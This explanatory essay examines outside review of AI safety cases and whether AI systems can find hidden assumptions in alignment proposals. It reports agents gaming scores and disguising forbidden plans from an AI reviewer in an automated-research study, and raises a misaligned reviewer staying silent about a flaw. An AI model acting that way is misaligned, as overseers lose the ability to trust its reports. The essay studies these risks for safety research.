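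Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview internally before its own staff could use it. Its account of the model, quoted in *joanv's Shortform*, describes "a successful alignment review". The timing was much better than for Opus 4.6, but the reviewers worked for the developer. In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model, and three days later it narrowed some of the claims. For instance, it clarified that people had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

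Outside reviewers don't always have full control over what they publish. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's 2026 reviews, although this power only led METR to reword one minor issue to reveal less about training. METR wants to limit the power to removing sensitive information. Participants had no right to approve publication of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a separate pilot assessment of several companies. METR called this a meaningful improvement but said that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

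Anthropic's current policy requires some outside review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, announced in February 2026, calls for a risk report every three to six months and for external review in certain circumstances. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no major conflicts of interest, and they see a text with few or no redactions. Since April, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, request a review and approve the choice of reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps a section on how to select reviewers and when to give them access.

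The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out that the Trust had not requested an external review of the August report. That report would have been a good candidate because Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and the report covered a model more capable than any the company had released.

Some members of Congress want reviews to come before further development. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they noted that OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. They asked whether Anthropic would also put comparable training runs or deployments on hold until METR finished reviewing the three break-ins.

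OpenAI went further in September 2026 by saying that safety cases should come before developers continue frontier training runs. A review at that stage could be early enough to stop a plan. But reviewers would lack the reassurance of a finished model's public record, which METR had for Opus 4.6. They would have to decide whether the developer's premises would still hold for a model that didn't exist yet.

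## Can AI systems find the hidden assumptions?

METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6 came after the model's release. An AI reviewer could be much faster, reading a safety case in minutes and reviewing it again whenever the developer changed it. But it would have to be good at describing cases in which a plan fails, and people would need a way to know when to believe it.

### Breaking computer programs

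Programming contests offer a clean test of whether a model can break a proposed solution, because a computer can check the result. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 324 wrong programs that people had submitted to Codeforces, a contest website. Given the problem and a wrong program, a model had to produce a valid input on which the program would fail. The researchers ran the wrong program and a correct one on that input and compared the answers. They left out programs that failed on random inputs, so a model usually had to work out what was wrong.

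In one of their illustrations, a program has to choose the most valuable combination of items for a bag that holds 9 kg. It always takes whatever is worth most per kilogram. The counterexample is one 7 kg item worth $8 and three 3 kg items worth $3 each. The program takes the 7 kg item, has no room for anything else and ends up with $8, although the three lighter items fit and are worth $9 together. The program's author had assumed that unused capacity doesn't matter.

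The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found a counterexample for about 9 percent of the programs, even though its contest rating implied that it could solve about 48 percent of the problems from scratch. Showing it a correct solution barely helped. Developers have since released far stronger models, so these scores are out of date, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that a model good at writing proposals is equally good at attacking them.

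Breaking an alignment proposal is also less well defined. Sinha and colleagues had a correct program for every problem, but nobody has a correct alignment proposal to compare with a doubtful one.

### Listing defeaters

Safety cases are closer to alignment proposals, since their claims are in ordinary language. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to list defeaters. They used a safety case for the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and part of a safety case for a small drone's battery. Human analysts had already listed 123 defeaters for the two cases. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, with no examples and no description of the system.

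The model fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15 percent. Its output also included five plausible problems with the drone that the analysts had overlooked, such as having to use extra power to dodge attacking birds. This is an impressive result for an old model that had so little information about the equipment. But some of its suggestions were far-fetched or repetitive, and the match rates don't show how many useless ones an analyst would have to read.

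Gohar and colleagues looked for a pattern in the 17 defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed, and found that the model struggled with defeaters that challenged an implicit assumption. For example, one claim about the accelerator relied on equipment that monitored a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, because a similar one could make it look as if the beam still had permission to run. None of GPT-3.5's defeaters were about the choice of signal. The sample is tiny and newer models may do better, but an overall match rate can hide a weakness in finding implicit assumptions, which matter most here.

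People also disagree about which AI-generated defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed ratings that two safety experts had given to 171 of them in an earlier study. The experts separately scored what each defeater said was wrong, where in the safety case the problem was, and why it mattered. For a car's cruise-control system, they gave the same score for the "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56 percent. Given how often each expert used each score, chance alone would have produced about 57 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance, was therefore

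(0.56 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02.

Across both safety cases in the study, the highest kappa for any part was 0.44. The figures for the "why" are low partly because both experts gave most defeaters the top score, which leaves less room to agree beyond chance.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to imitate the ratings on which the experts agreed, and it did so fairly well. This could save time, but the experts had rated whether a defeater was specific and reasonable, so the software's ratings don't show a developer whether the defeater would invalidate the claim.

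### Research with a score and research without one

By 2026, AI agents could do some alignment research with very little help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

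The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result on each benchmark. A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, had closed 75 percent of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. This stopped an agent from doing well by improving only the easiest benchmark.

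For all ten behaviours, the agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the agents' methods clearly worked by the measures Chen and colleagues had chosen.

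Claude Opus 4.8 also acted as a reviewer. One copy read each method's code and rejected the method if it used forbidden data. Another compared the code with the agent's paper and rejected the method if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the result. The second check is a narrow search for missing premises, and it suits an AI system well because the code is something definite to compare with the paper.

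After the runs, a further AI check of the agents' full records, including their reasoning, found cheating in 39 of 1,601. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the attempts became a reported method. The true number could be higher, since this check may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

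*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* deliberately studied problems that already had benchmarks, and contrasted them with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where success is much harder to judge. An agent can't improve its score on a failure that nobody has thought to measure. It also has no reason to ask whether a deception benchmark would catch a model that reports what people believe. The study's title was later changed to drop "reliably" and add "well-characterized", which describes the result more fairly.

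Agents have done much worse without a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders might have undervalued approaches unlike their own. But the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, which is closer to what a reviewer does when looking for a hidden assumption.

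### Why arguments are harder to judge than experiments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith attributes this difference to how people judge research. He distinguishes three kinds.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a chosen measure improved | Making a model less sycophantic on a benchmark |
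| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | The original debate proposal; the ELK report |

Research is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense if nobody can test it before they have to judge it. Philosophy is an example, and philosophers still disagree about most of their big questions. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could check its predictions. The search for a proposal's hidden assumptions is also mostly conceptual, at least until somebody tests an assumption with an experiment, as Farquhar and colleagues did with "banana".

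Carlsmith adds that people rarely judge a piece of work by its content alone. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a detailed and consistent story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a thorough review from a respected colleague shows that the colleague seriously tried to find problems, but an equally thorough-looking review from an AI system may only show that the system has learned what thorough reviews look like.

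He is nevertheless fairly hopeful. People can check experimental alignment research reasonably well, so he expects to be able to automate it earlier. Developers could then use a huge amount of automated experimental work to find out when AI systems deserve trust on conceptual questions. For example, researchers could:

- plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who had missed them find them with AI help
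- keep recent results out of a model's training data and see whether non-specialists can use the model to rediscover them
- train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to learn how it might behave on problems that they can't

This plan looks circular if developers need a lot of conceptual research to build an AI system that can do conceptual research. Carlsmith replies that they may not need much, just as they could build an AI system that does physics without doing much physics themselves. He also asks only for AI systems as good as the best human researchers, and people should be able to judge these systems' work more easily than a superintelligence's.

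Carlsmith's argument is strongest as a case for running experiments on whether AI help improves people's judgment, which would be useful even if they showed that it doesn't. The difficult step is moving from problems people can check to problems they can't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can directly measure whether a skill has carried over to a task if nobody can tell when the task was done well. Carlsmith admits that mistakes here could be especially serious, because a developer who relies on a bad safety case may not get another chance.

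Bowkis and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, also expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to spot than human errors, even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as giving a test for secret scheming the filename "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model.

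People still choose the target in most of this work. For example, the agents in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. But Bowkis and colleagues note that humans had devised the measure of success. If agents start to devise their own measures, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

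### Does AI review just move the difficulty?

Suppose the developer in the inspection plan decides to go ahead unless an AI reviewer finds a serious hidden assumption. The plan then depends on the premise that the reviewer would find one if it existed. Nobody knows how to establish this for questions that people can't check themselves, so the developer now faces the difficulty of knowing whether to trust the reviewer.

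A defender can reply that people don't need to trust a breaker who gives them a counterexample. Finding a factor of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Similarly, the human simulator took skill to think of, but most readers can follow it in a few minutes. It would have been just as useful if an unreliable AI system had suggested it.

An AI reviewer can usefully add to a list of hidden assumptions even if most of its suggestions are wrong. If it suggests twenty premises and nineteen are wrong, the developer takes an afternoon to check them and gains one worth testing. But if the reviewer finds nothing, its report is only as reliable as the reviewer, because a person can check a counterexample but can't confirm that none exists without repeating the search.

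It can also fail when the reviewer does find something. A counterexample might depend on a fact that people can't verify, like the one about transistors in the ELK report. Or people might understand the case but disagree about whether it is too far-fetched, as Christiano and his critics did.

A more ordinary problem is that an AI reviewer may produce more possible defeaters than people have time to check. If it produces 400 and a person needs half an hour for each, checking them all takes 200 hours. The developer could have another AI system choose the best twenty, but would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about letting an agent pick the most important papers from a large body of research.

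More reviewers help only if they miss different things. If each of five reviewers independently has a 60 percent chance of noticing a false premise, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. If the five are copies of one model with the same blind spots, that chance could be as high as 40 percent. Models from different companies might do better, but they are trained on much of the same text and could share some blind spots.

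The worry with a misaligned AI reviewer is that it could keep quiet about the flaw that matters, which would leave no faulty argument for anyone to examine. Carlsmith thinks developers might still get useful experimental work from such a system if they can check the work very thoroughly and prevent the system from doing harm. He is less optimistic about conceptual work because the checks are weaker.

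Developers can partly measure how well an AI system finds hidden assumptions by planting some in a proposal, as suggested in the assumption ledger for the inspection plan. A reviewer that finds 18 of 20 planted premises is plainly better than one that finds five. But people had to think of all 20, so the test is a weaker measure of whether a reviewer can find premises that wouldn't occur to them. Famous cases are also limited as tests, because a current model has probably learned about obfuscated arguments and human simulators from published discussions.

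A fairer test could borrow the design of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Researchers who had privately found a flaw in their own unpublished proposal could give AI reviewers the draft they wrote before noticing it, and grade the answers. The test should include some proposals in which experts had searched hard and found no serious flaw, to measure how often the reviewers raise false alarms. Human breakers could review the same proposals under the same time limit, which would also provide some of the missing evidence about how well people do.
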